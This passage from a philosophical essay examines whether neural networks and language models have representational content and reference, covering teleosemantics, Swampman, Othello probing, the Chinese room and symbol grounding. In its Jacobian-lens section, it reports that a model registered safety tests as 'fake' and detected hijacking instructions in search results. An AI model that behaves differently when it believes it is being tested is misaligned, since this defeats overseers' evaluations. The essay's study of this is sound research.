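Dretske returned to the problem in the 1980s. He kept the idea of a signal that makes something certain, now calling it indication, and added that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. In his 1988 version, a state acquires this function when, through learning, it comes to control movement because of what it indicates. Suppose that during training a pigeon has a certain state only when a lamp is on, and pecking at those times brings grain. Conditioning will connect the state to pecking because the state indicates that the lamp is on. If a reflection triggers the same state a month later, the pigeon misrepresents the lamp as being on. The account also explains how content can affect behaviour, since the pigeon pecks today because of what the state indicated during training.

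But an indicator of one thing usually indicates many others. Dretske's example was a marine bacterium that cannot tolerate oxygen. Tiny magnets inside it line up with the Earth's field and guide it down to sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium swims upwards and dies. This looks like a mistake if the magnets are supposed to indicate where there is no oxygen, but not if they are supposed to indicate the local magnetic field, which they still do.

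In 1986 Dretske concluded that a creature can represent a thing itself, rather than nearer signs of it, only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect the thing. No fixed list of signs could then be what the creature represents instead. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, so the list is complete by then. By 1988 Dretske seems to have dropped this condition for content in general, but he still held that content explains behaviour only where learning was involved. On that view, if the connection between the frog's state and its snap is innate, the state's meaning does not explain the snap, whatever that meaning is.

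### What explains success

Shea (2018) argues in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that representations help to explain how a system succeeds at a task. For Shea, a system has a task if it produces some outcome robustly, across a range of inputs and conditions, and if something has stabilised that outcome. Natural selection, learning from feedback, and the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival can each do this. An engineer's design can also give a system a task.

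Next, there must be parts inside the system whose relations to the world it can exploit. One such relation is correlation, where a part's being in state *F* changes the probability that something else is in state *G*:

*P*(*G* | *F*) ≠ *P*(*G*)

Shea also requires the correlation to hold for a single underlying reason, so that it will carry over to new cases. The other main relation is structural correspondence, in which relations among the parts match relations among things outside the system, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. A part represents the thing whose correlation or correspondence with it most directly explains how the system does its task.

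Shea illustrates this with a machine that moves along a line until it reaches a power source. One component, *r*, correlates with the machine's position, and another, *t*, correlates with the location of the power source. A third computes the remaining distance, δ = *t* − *r*, which sets the machine's speed. The component *r* also correlates with the activity of the sensor that feeds it, but this explains the machine's success only when combined with the fact that the sensor's activity correlates with position. So *r* represents position rather than sensor activity. This is a more principled way of choosing between near and distant causes than Dretske had, although Shea allows that in simple systems the choice between contents may remain partly unsettled.

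Unlike Kolchinsky and Wolpert, Shea also distinguishes error from failure, and he allows for systematic error. Missing a predator is much worse for an animal than fleeing from a shadow, so selection may tune the animal to raise the alarm too often. Most of its alarms are then false, even though it is working as selection shaped it to. Critics have said that Shea's conditions are too easy to meet. A plant that closes its flowers in response to either cold or darkness already counts as minimally robust.

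### Learning by gradient descent

Engineers train a neural network by gradient descent. The network makes a prediction, a formula scores how wrong it was, and the training program shifts each of the network's numerical weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the score. After millions of repetitions, the network has its particular weights largely because they helped it predict. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that it would be hard to attribute any content to a language model using a theory that relied on biological evolution alone. Millikan, Dretske and Shea all allow functions that come from learning, so their theories don't have to deny that a language model's states have content, though they differ over what those states would mean.

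The language model inside the booking assistant might have a state that occurs when a user wants to fly on a Tuesday. On Millikan's account, the model's earlier layers are producers and its later layers are consumers, and training has fitted them to each other. What the later layers needed from the state depends on what training rewarded. While the model was learning to predict text, they may have needed only a sign that words such as "Tuesday" were likely to follow. If later training rewarded the model for completing bookings correctly, they needed something that corresponded to the day of the trip, and the same state could have come to mean that the trip is on a Tuesday.

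On Dretske's account, training is an almost ideal case of recruitment, because it increases a state's influence on the output because of what the state indicates. But hardly any state of a network makes anything certain. A model that receives only text is also like the bacterium, since a state that indicates the day of travel does so by indicating words about it. And if the company fixes the weights when training ends, the model can't recruit any more routes to the same fact, much like Loewer's dead animal.

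In Shea's account, representation depends more on how the model works internally. Feedback during training can give the model a task, and a component that tracks the day represents the day if the model relies on it to perform that task. A model that uses shortcuts instead may make good bookings without having any such component.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) objects that, although natural selection does not presuppose meaning, teleosemantics applies only where a system already makes organised use of its states, and does not explain how such use arises. Before training, a neural network's weights are random and its later layers make no organised use of its states. Gradient descent then builds, at the same time, the parts that produce these states and the parts that use them. Researchers can watch this happen by saving the weights at every stage, but teleosemantic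 theories do not identify when a state that influences later layers begins to represent something.

### Swampman

In 1987 Davidson imagined that a chance collision of particles produces an exact physical replica of him, which he called Swampman. Swampman goes home, greets Davidson's friends and talks about philosophy, and nobody notices a difference. But Swampman has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything. If functions depend on history, no part of him has a function, and if content depends on function, he has no beliefs. This seems absurd to many people, who think that what someone believes now depends on what he is like now.

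The objection also applies to machines. A random number generator could, by an enormous coincidence, produce all the weights of a trained network, and the resulting network would book the same flights. An ordinary copy of the trained network differs because training explains why its weights are as they are.

Some defenders of functional theories drop the claim that functions depend on history. On Bence Nanay's theory, roughly, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's eyes have functions from the start. This answers the objection, but other philosophers have heavily criticised his account.

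Millikan and Neander maintain that beliefs depend on history, and they reject the intuition that Swampman has them. There could not be water without H₂O, because water is H₂O, though in 1700 it was natural to suppose otherwise. Beliefs may likewise have a hidden nature that depends on their history. Some biological categories, such as offspring, also depend on history. Swampman is not the child of Davidson's parents, however closely he resembles Davidson. The analogy is strained if Swampman is conscious, because something presumably seems red to him when he looks at a tomato, and that already looks like a state with content. David Papineau replies that Swampman might have beliefs, but that teleosemantics is a claim about what beliefs are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Peter Schulte objects that a theory which aims to reduce beliefs to something else cannot allow even a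 possible exception.

Shea concedes that Swampman has no settled content at first, but says he would soon acquire some, as his dealings with the world started to stabilise some of his behaviour. Shea requires history because it makes some outcomes successes and others failures. The network with accidental weights would reliably book Tuesday flights for people who asked for Tuesday, but apart from its users' wishes, nothing would yet make Tuesday right and Wednesday wrong. I think this is the best of the replies, because it ties the need for history to the possibility of error. Its drawback is that Swampman behaves the same way just before and just after his states acquire content, so content adds nothing to the immediate causes of what he does. Shea can accept this, since he wants to use content to explain why behaviour succeeds or fails.

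### Looking inside a network

Whichever account is right, a state can represent the day of travel only if it varies with the day and the system uses that state. Researchers test these conditions separately. To find out whether a feature is present in a network, they record the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input, and train a small classifier called a probe to predict the feature from them. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer, while a nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network. If the probe does well on activations it was not trained on, the activations contain information about the feature.

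A network can carry a great deal of information that it never uses, so carrying information is not enough for representation. A powerful probe may also compute the information itself instead of reading it from the network. For example, the moves of a board game determine the position, so a powerful enough probe could work out the position from any network that merely recorded the moves.

Researchers therefore change the activations so that the probe gives a different answer, let the network continue, and check whether its output changes as it would if the network used that feature. With the booking assistant, they would make the probe's answer change from "Tuesday" to "Wednesday", leave the user's message unchanged, and see which day's ticket the assistant bought.

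### The Othello network

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. It uses Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, such as "E3" or "D6", only to predict a legal next move. They didn't give it the rules or show it a board.

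After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorisation alone does not explain this, because the error rate on the full test was still only 0.02 per cent when one of the four possible opening moves was left out, with Li and colleagues removing every game that began with it from the training data.

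They then trained probes to report whether each square was empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47 per cent of the time. As a control, they also probed a network with random weights. The lowest error rates in any layer were:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
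| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Decoding needs a control, because probes did much better than guessing even on a random network that had learned nothing. The fall in the error rate to 1.7 per cent on the trained network is harder to dismiss, because the same kind of probe could not get below 25 per cent on the random one.

Li and colleagues picked one square and adjusted the network's activations, a little at a time, until the probe's output for that square changed to a different state. They had to do this in several successive layers, because later layers would otherwise recompute the original position from the unaltered activations. They compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each wrong or missing move as an error. Over 1,000 positions that could arise in play, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for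 its predictions before the intervention. Over another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. Those positions cannot have appeared in its training games, so its predictions were not based on memorized moves that usually follow them.

These altered states look very much like misrepresentations. The moves so far have put a white disc on a square, but the activations now correspond to a black one, and the network makes the errors that a player who misremembered that square would make. Shea's account also gives good reason to say that the activations represent the board, because the position of the discs explains which moves are legal. However, the random games had no physical board, only a position that follows mathematically from the moves. The experiment shows that a network can represent a structure behind its data, but not that its states refer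 to objects in the world.

The linear probes did poorly when trained to classify discs as black or white, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a linear probe works well on the same network when trained to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. So a probe may fail only because researchers have described the feature differently from the way the network encodes it. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) has since used new probing methods to extend the investigation to several other language models.

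### Good predictions from patchy rules

A network can also predict well without a single, consistent model of what it is predicting. It might learn hundreds of local rules, each of which gives the colour of a disc in some common situation, and get most positions right by adding them up. A probe would then find most of the board, and interventions would often work, even though the network had no general method for updating the board. Li and colleagues' network trained on championship games may partly work this way. About 95 per cent of its top predictions were legal, but even the best probe misclassified more than 9 per cent of the squares. The probe may have missed information that was in the network, or the network may have predicted legal moves using an only partly accurate representation of the board.

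A clearer case in language comes from *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, a 2019 study cited in *Representation in large language models* (2025). It tested networks that did well on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another. The networks got many of their correct answers by saying "yes" when the second sentence reused the words of the first. This shortcut fails for "The judge was paid by the banker" and "The judge paid the banker", because the second sentence reuses the words of the first but doesn't follow from it. The networks did very badly on examples built to expose the shortcut.

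Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025), in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, make the much broader claim that language models rely mainly on which words occur together and so fail to form globally consistent representations of what they write about. They offer this as a reason for designing models differently. The existence of shortcuts is not enough to support the claim, because a model may use shortcuts for some tasks and richer representations for others.

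### Words that a model does not write

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report evidence of such a mixture in Claude, a family of language models made by Anthropic. Their method, the Jacobian lens, looks for internal states that dispose a model to say a particular word, now or later. They measure how a small change to the activations *h* in layer ℓ would alter the activations in the final layer, and average the result over many positions in 1,000 texts:

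*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(ℓ)

Multiplying a layer's activations by this matrix and then applying the model's usual final step for choosing words gives a ranked list of words. The averaging picks out states that tend to make the model output a word across many contexts, rather than in just one.

These words often appear in neither the input nor the output. When Gurnee and colleagues asked one model to count to five while introspecting, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the model counted. In other cases, the lens showed that the model had registered a bug in code, or hidden instructions in search results that were meant to hijack it.

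Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed these states. The model could still write fluently, parse its input and make many automatic inferences, but it did poorly on more complex reasoning. In some safety tests that put a model in an invented scenario to see whether it will misbehave, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". Removing the corresponding states could lead to harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the states that the training had created largely undid the improvement.

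Gurnee and colleagues call this set of states a workspace, after a neuroscientific theory that information becomes available for reasoning and report when the brain broadcasts it to many processes at once. They do not claim that the model has the brain's architecture, and they take no position on whether it has experiences. The lens mostly finds concepts that correspond to a single word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. Independent checks are at an early stage. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) commented on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* after several exchanges with the team, which revised its report partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model.

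The interventions are good evidence that the model uses these states, but it is harder to say what the states mean. In Othello, researchers could compare the probe's answer with the true position, whereas the lens gives them only a word that the model is disposed to say. A state that the lens labels "fake" might represent that the situation is a test, or only that the names and details in the text are implausible, just as the frog's state might mean food or a dark speck. If the state occurs in a real situation that happens to look contrived, the model has made a mistake on the first reading but not on the second. For the frog, the answer depends on an ancestral environment that no longer exists. With a network, researchers could train it again on data in which tests look realistic and some real situations look contrived, and see whether the state comes to track tests or implausible details.

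## Whether a language model's words refer to the world

When the booking assistant writes "Your flight to Lisbon leaves on Tuesday", the sentence seems to be about a city in Portugal and a day of the week. Yet the language model that produced it may have learned only from text. Someone who says that its words refer to Lisbon might mean only that they do so just as the words on a travel poster do. Or they might be making the much stronger claim that the assistant itself refers to Lisbon by using them.

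### The Chinese room

In 1980, John Searle published the best-known argument against machine understanding. He imagines himself locked in a room, where people outside pass him questions written in Chinese, which he cannot read. He uses an English rule book to choose which characters to send back, identifying them only by their shapes. The rules are so good that his answers pass for a native speaker's, yet he still understands no Chinese. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, so he concludes that running a program cannot by itself make a computer understand Chinese.

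He later set the argument out in steps:

1. A computer program is purely syntactic, which means that it specifies what to do with symbols by their form and not by their meaning.
2. Minds have semantics, because thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.
4. Therefore, running a program is not sufficient for having a mind.

Searle uses the room to support the third premise. The man inside has all the syntax that a Chinese-speaking computer could have, but he doesn't learn from it what a single character means. The program's performance makes no difference, since Searle assumes that its answers are perfect. This is a problem for *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (Havlík, 2023), which treats the success of neural networks as empirical evidence against Searle. Their success does count against some of his remarks about what would be hard for computers,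 such as recognising faces, but not against the third premise.

Havlík's objection to the first premise is better. He argues that even to follow a formal rule, a computer has to identify a mark as a particular symbol and register its position among other symbols, and he counts this as minimal semantic content. But a machine that sorts coins also has to tell them apart. If this is content, it is about the marks themselves and doesn't connect the character for "tree" to trees.

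According to the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of the system that produces the answers. The whole system, including the rule book and the paper he works on, might understand Chinese, just as a person understands English although none of her neurons does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

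This answer assumes that if something inside the man understood Chinese, he would understand it too. The assumption needs defending, because much happens in people's heads without their knowledge. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, agrees that the man's failure to understand does not imply the system's. He thinks the Chinese room argument instead leaves us with the task of explaining how a system could understand Chinese when the part that manipulates its symbols does not.

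Supporters of the robot reply would put the computer inside a robot with cameras and limbs, so that its symbols have causal connections with the things they stand for. Searle responds by putting the man inside the robot. The camera's signals reach him as more Chinese characters, and some of the characters he sends out move the robot's arms, but he knows neither fact. Searle adds that supporters of the reply give up the claim he was attacking, because they now require something besides symbols. That is a fair point against anyone who thinks a program is enough for understanding. But someone who thinks a program and the right causal connections are together enough has conceded nothing, and can repeat that what the man knows does not settle what the robot understands.

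### A dictionary that defines words only by other words

In 1990 Stevan Harnad drew a more specific problem from Searle's argument. The symbol grounding problem is how a system's symbols could have meanings that belong to the system when it has only other symbols to go on. Harnad illustrates it with someone who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every word they look up leads only to more characters they don't understand.

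Harnad's own solution was to connect some of the symbols to the senses. A system would store copies of the patterns that objects make on its sensors and learn which features distinguish one category from another. Once "horse" and "stripes" have a sensory basis, the system can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", even if it has never seen a zebra. So Harnad accepts that a system can learn a great deal from words alone, provided that some words get their meaning from another source.

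Searle holds that his room lacks understanding and that no program could supply it just by running. Harnad's dictionary lacks a connection between symbols and things, but he expects that a suitably built machine could have one. An engineer might therefore solve Harnad's problem and still have to answer Searle. Müller makes a similar distinction between an easy problem, how to explain and reproduce what meaning enables a system to do, and a hard problem, how physical processes give rise to meaning at all. He thinks the hard problem involves conscious experience and recommends working on the easy one.

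### The octopus on the cable

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller devised a thought experiment about systems that learn language from text. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus, which knows no English, taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by it. They argue that the octopus cannot learn what the expressions mean because it has had access only to the expressions themselves.

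They also predicted that the octopus would eventually give itself away, for example when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now answer questions like this quite plausibly, so the prediction has not held up well, but the claim about meaning doesn't depend on it. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, consider a version in which the castaways never notice the difference. It still seems that the octopus's messages mean something only to the castaways.

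The octopus example is convincing partly because the octopus never finds out whether its advice worked. Suppose a castaway follows its instructions for a raft, the raft sinks, and she sends an angry signal that the octopus learns to avoid provoking. After years of this, the octopus has internal states that have lasted because they helped it describe rafts that float. It has still never seen a raft, but it is no longer so obvious that its messages have nothing to do with rafts. Most language models that people talk to have received roughly this kind of correction.

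### Five kinds of grounding

A language model converts each word or part of a word into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and transforms these vectors by algebra. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the question of how such vectors could be about anything outside language the vector grounding problem. They think that the discussion has suffered from a confusion between five things that people call grounding:

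- Referential grounding connects a representation with what it represents, as the word "dog" is connected with dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it with other representations that come from perception or movement, such as a stored image of a dog.
- Relational grounding connects words with other words, for instance "dog" with "pet" and "furry".
- Communicative grounding is what speakers do when they check that they have understood each other and are talking about the same dog.
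- Epistemic grounding connects words with a store of information, such as a database of facts about dogs.

Coelho Mollo and Millière take referential grounding as basic because the other four kinds presuppose it. A remembered image of a dog is itself a representation, and so is a database entry. Two people can make sure they mean the same thing only if they already mean something. Relations between words don't settle what the words refer to, because any number of networks of words could be equally coherent, and something outside a network has to make it describe this world rather than another. The exceptions are words like "and" and "or", whose meaning may consist entirely in how they relate to other expressions.

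By this reasoning, Harnad's own solution is incomplete, because it connects words only with sensory states and doesn't explain why those states are about anything. Harnad could reply that the states are about horses because horses cause them. But then causation would explain the reference, and horses can also causally affect a system through other people's words. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that of the five kinds of grounding only referential grounding is relevant to the problem, but denies that Coelho Mollo and Millière have solved it.

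### What human feedback selects for

One proposed solution combines two conditions from teleosemantics. A state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and selection or learning has preserved the state because it carries that information.

The first condition is easy to meet. What people write about Lisbon depends on what Lisbon is like, so patterns in their writing carry information about the city, and a model trained on their writing picks some of it up. The connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection with enriched uranium. They have never been near any, yet they can think and talk about it because of what others have told them. The comparison holds only in part, because people who learn about uranium from books have also handled stones and metal. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede in a later summary that language models differ substantially from biological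 systems because they depend completely on other people's reports.

For the second condition they rely mainly on the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers to the same question and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and the training program then adjusts the language model's weights so that its answers score higher, while keeping it fairly close to its original behaviour. (A newer method skips the second model and trains directly on the preferred and rejected answers.) People are supposed to prefer factually accurate answers, among other things. They argue that training therefore preserves internal states that help the model give true answers, and whether an answer about Lisbon is true depends on Lisbon, not on patterns in text. On this view, the states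 acquire the function of carrying information about the city. A model with such states can still make mistakes, and when it does, it misrepresents Lisbon.

A person who rates a model's answers can reward only what seems true to her. If most raters share a false belief about Lisbon, training will favour answers that agree with it. This raises the question of whether the model's states have been selected for carrying information about Lisbon or about what raters believe. The
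question resembles the dispute over whether the frog's state means food or a dark speck, but it is harder for Coelho Mollo and Millière because a true answer helps to shape the model's weights only if somebody approves of it, whereas a fly feeds a frog whatever anyone thinks.

If the model's states concern what raters believe about a city, rather than the city itself, they still concern something outside language, because people's beliefs are not made of text. But a falsehood that raters commonly believe would then not count as an error. Training would give a stronger case that the states concern the world if its result did not depend on anyone's opinion, for instance if a program checked whether the assistant had bought a ticket for the day the user named.

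### What prediction selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that learning to predict text can sometimes be enough. During this first stage of training, the penalty for each word is

−log₂ *p*(next word | previous words).

A model's penalty is 3 bits if it gives the actual next word a probability of 1/8, and only 1 bit if that probability is 1/2. An ideal code based on the model's predictions would need the same number of bits to store the word, so learning to predict text is the same as learning to compress it. People can write about a trip on a particular day of the week in countless ways, but there are only seven days. A model that keeps track of the day can use far fewer weights than one that memorises the sentences, so training should favour states that track what the text describes.

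Their main evidence is the Othello network, whose internal states track the position on the board even though it was trained only on lists of moves. They add that a model may acquire such a function temporarily from its prompt alone. If a user gives it several colour names with their RGB values and then asks for the values for "cyan", the right answer doesn't depend on which words usually follow which.

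When the paper first circulated in April 2023, the idea that prediction alone could supply reference was a speculative addition to the argument from human feedback. A June 2025 revision made it a separate, second argument and added the point about compression. The journal version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (February 2026), still rests on the same two conditions.

Coelho Mollo and Millière rightly limit the argument to a few domains. Every list of moves in the Othello network's training data was legal, so a network that tracked the true position always predicted better than one that did not. Ordinary writing includes mistakes, lies and fiction. If a travel blogger misremembers the day she flew, a model will predict the rest of her story best by tracking the day she thinks it was. So outside games and similar domains, prediction seems to select for states that track what writers say about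 the world, which is only sometimes true.

### Bodies and pictures

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model can refer to things without seeing them or having a body, because a model that has learned only from text can meet both of their conditions for reference. They also reject the common suggestion that a camera or a robot arm would be enough, because adding one doesn't change what the model's states have been selected for.

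SayCan, a robot system from 2022, uses a language model to break an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps, beginning with finding an apple and picking it up. Other software moves the robot. The language model was not trained on whether the robot brought back an apple, so the robot's actions had no effect on its weights. A simulated agent from 2020 makes a better case for reference, though it has no physical body. It explored a virtual room, learned names for unfamiliar objects ("This is a dax"), and received a reward when it picked up the right object on request.

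In 2023 they denied that CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, refers to anything outside its data, because its training rewarded only correct pairings. This is hard to reconcile with what they say about the Othello model. If training a model to predict moves can favour states that track the board, because the board explains the moves, then training one to match photographs with captions could favour states that track dogs, because dogs explain why certain photographs go with certain captions. So either both models can refer, or neither can without further training.

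Coelho Mollo and Millière now point to newer models that control robots directly, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images and language with the positions and movements of the robot's body. At least some of the internal states in these models persist because they help the robot act successfully. Having a body still doesn't guarantee reference, but training these models selects partly for successful bodily action, which was not the case in SayCan.

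### Words that refer through other people

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept an odd consequence of their appeal to history, which is that two models with identical weights may differ in what their words refer to. Suppose one model is fully trained, including on human feedback, while another is trained only to predict text but ends up with the same weights by coincidence. Both tell a traveller that Lisbon has an airport, and both produce the sentence by the same calculations. The second model's states can refer only in domains where learning to predict text was enough to establish reference, so its sentence may not be about Lisbon even though the first model's is.

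Externalists about language avoid this result by looking at the history of the words instead of the history of the machine. In 1975, Hilary Putnam wrote that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but that his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his linguistic community could tell them apart. Saul Kripke argued that names work similarly. A person can refer to a historical figure she knows almost nothing about, as long as the name reached her through a chain of speakers that goes back to its bearer. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever extended this approach to artificial systems in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied it to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), arguing that the models learn from words that already have a history of referring to things, not from bare shapes. If that history is enough, the octopus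 can refer to coconuts without ever having seen one.

If a name refers through a chain of speakers who pass it on, whether a language model's words refer depends on what it takes to join that chain. Kripke thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. If she hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark, she is not talking about the emperor. It is not clear that a language model intends anything, so on Kripke's account its words might not refer.

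In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Jumbly Grindrod makes reference depend less on the speaker. He argues that critics have applied theories of mental content where they should have applied theories of linguistic content, and one of the theories he uses is Ruth Millikan's. Millikan holds that words have functions of their own. People keep using the word "Lisbon" because it has often enough helped them talk about Lisbon, much as hearts persist because they pump blood. A model reproduces the word because people used it this way, so its copy has the same function. If ants happened to trace "Lisbon" in the sand, the marks would have no such function, because the word's usefulness would not help explain why they were there.

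This account convincingly explains how the words mean something. On this account, "Your flight leaves on Tuesday" is about Tuesday, and is false if the ticket is for Wednesday. But the words on an airport departure board also have meaning in this way, and nobody would say that the board means anything by them. To mean something by a sentence, in the usual sense, a speaker has to use it with an intention, such as getting a listener to believe something. Bender and Koller were asking for such an intention. The octopus's messages could therefore be meaningful English, as externalists say, even though the octopus means nothing by them.

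Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim falls between these two. They argue that a model's internal states have content, and that its sentences get meaning from the states that help produce them. They explicitly don't claim that the model understands its sentences or performs acts such as asserting. Their view can conflict with the externalist one. Suppose the state that leads the assistant to write "Tuesday" was selected for tracking the cheapest day to fly. The English word still means Tuesday, but if the sentence takes its meaning from the assistant's state, it is about prices, and the user has misunderstood it. Coelho Mollo and Millière take this possibility seriously, and suggest that training may give models contents that don't match human concepts at all.

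A 2026 survey co-written by Millière traces the disputes about language models to deep disagreements over the nature of language and cognition. Some of the disagreement about reference, however, is only apparent, because an externalist can grant that the assistant intends nothing, and Bender and Koller's argument about intentions gives no reason to deny that its words are about Lisbon.

### Goals before meaning

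Müller argues that an agent cannot have semantics unless it has goals. If a symbol has a meaning, there are right and wrong ways to use it, and he thinks nothing can be right or wrong for a system that isn't trying to achieve anything. He doesn't consider goals sufficient, though, because he thinks plants have goals but no semantics.

He argues against the zero semantic commitment condition, a strict condition that Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi placed on any solution to the symbol grounding problem. A solution may not assume that the agent has any meaning built in, and it may not let anyone supply meanings from outside. The agent may use only its own capacities and resources. The motive is understandable, because an explanation of where meaning comes from should not assume that some meaning is already there.

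Taddeo and Floridi believe that their proposal, action-based semantics, satisfies the condition. They describe a simple machine that follows a wall. Its internal states correlate with its actions and serve as the first meanings of its symbols. The purpose of the action does not help produce these meanings, since a purpose would bring in a standard from outside.

Müller replies with a dilemma. If the machine is trying to follow the wall, it has a goal, and somebody must have built it in or supplied it, which the condition forbids. Floridi himself rejects rival robots because something built into them marks certain results as successes. But if the machine has no goal, its behaviour is like a sunflower's turning towards the sun, which Floridi agrees has no meaning. Nothing would then make the correlation between a state and an action a symbol, because the machine could not use it wrongly.

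Taken literally, the condition forbids only built-in meaning, and Müller says that a system can have goals without meaning. Taddeo and Floridi could therefore allow the machine a goal, but they would then have to withdraw their objection to robots with built-in standards of success, and their condition would exclude much less than they wanted. If they forbid built-in goals as well, the condition excludes too much. Müller notes that a species might develop symbols for food and shelter over many generations, with each generation inheriting part of what it needs, and the condition seems to rule this out. A child would also fail it, since she is born wanting food and company and learns to talk from adults who already can.

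A language model fails it more obviously, because its training data and its feedback both come from people who already mean things by what they say. Coelho Mollo and Millière have a good answer. They separate the question of how a system came to have meaningful states from the question of whether it has them now or its users merely read meaning into it. A child gets her thoughts about uranium from other people, but they are still her own thoughts. Similarly, a model could get its meanings from people without those meanings depending on how anyone interprets its output.

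Müller's requirement of a goal is harder to deal with. He raises it in response to Luc Steels, who announced in 2008 that robots communicating about their surroundings had solved the grounding problem. Müller asks for whom their communication counts as a success, since the programmers had decided what success was. Wojciech Kryszak asks the same about training on human feedback in a comment on the summary by Coelho Mollo and Millière. He compares language models with the controllers that keep industrial machinery at a set temperature or speed. Engineers adjust a controller until it behaves successfully, and they also judge whether it does. So why should a language model's states refer to anything if the controller's do not?

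Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that the controller's states might well represent temperature, since they hold that a system can have representations without a mind. They can also point out that training finds internal states that nobody specified in advance, whereas an engineer usually knows what each part of a controller is for. But people chose the standard of success in both cases. If an agent can have semantics only when the goal is its own, as Müller's question to Steels suggests, then a model does not meet his requirement just because training has made it accurate. The model would also have to be trying to be accurate.

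## Whether acting well requires a model of the world

On Müller's account, meaning depends on goals. Goals might in turn depend on representation, if a system could pursue them successfully only with a world model. A world model is stored structure that lets the system predict how its environment will change, including in response to its own actions. Alternatively, a good policy might be enough. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it has observed so far, and a rule such as "if something is in the way, turn left" contains no obvious prediction. In practice, the distinction is not always clear. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers use "world model" for video generators, simulators and much else. On some views, even a policy implicitly contains a world model.

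### Robots without maps

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a robot that can keep looking at it doesn't need to store a copy. He built robots in layers, each connecting sensors to motors. In one robot, the lowest layer steered it away from anything its sonar detected nearby. A second layer made it wander by choosing a new random heading every few seconds, and a third picked out distant places and steered toward them. All the layers ran at once, and the higher ones could override the lower ones. The robot crossed cluttered rooms without storing a map.

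Brooks objected to the representation schemes of traditional AI and to explicit goals inside the machine, but he allowed "partial models of the world". A historical review quotes this reply to the many readers who thought he rejected representation altogether. The review shares its title, *Intelligence without Representation*, with his paper.

The robots had mixed success. Herbert, which roamed offices looking for drink cans, was very unreliable, and nobody recorded it fetching a can from start to finish without a fault. The upper layers of such robots interfere with the lower ones, so engineers cannot design each layer separately. This interference may have limited the robots more than their lack of a map did.

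### The steam-engine governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made a more general case in 1995, using the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. A mill needs its engine to run at a steady speed, but the engine speeds up when workers disconnect a machine and slows down when the boiler pressure drops. One could imagine a device that measures the speed, compares it with the target, calculates how far to turn the steam valve, turns it, and starts again. Watt's governor has no such stages:

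1. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each of which ends in a heavy ball.
2. When the engine speeds up, the spindle turns faster and the balls swing outwards and upwards.
3. The rising arms pull on a linkage that partly closes the steam valve.
4. Less steam reaches the engine, so it slows down, the arms drop, and the valve opens again.

A single equation describes how the angle *θ* between the arms and the spindle changes:

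d²*θ*/d*t*² = (*nω*)² cos *θ* sin *θ* − (*g*/*l*) sin *θ* − *r* d*θ*/d*t*

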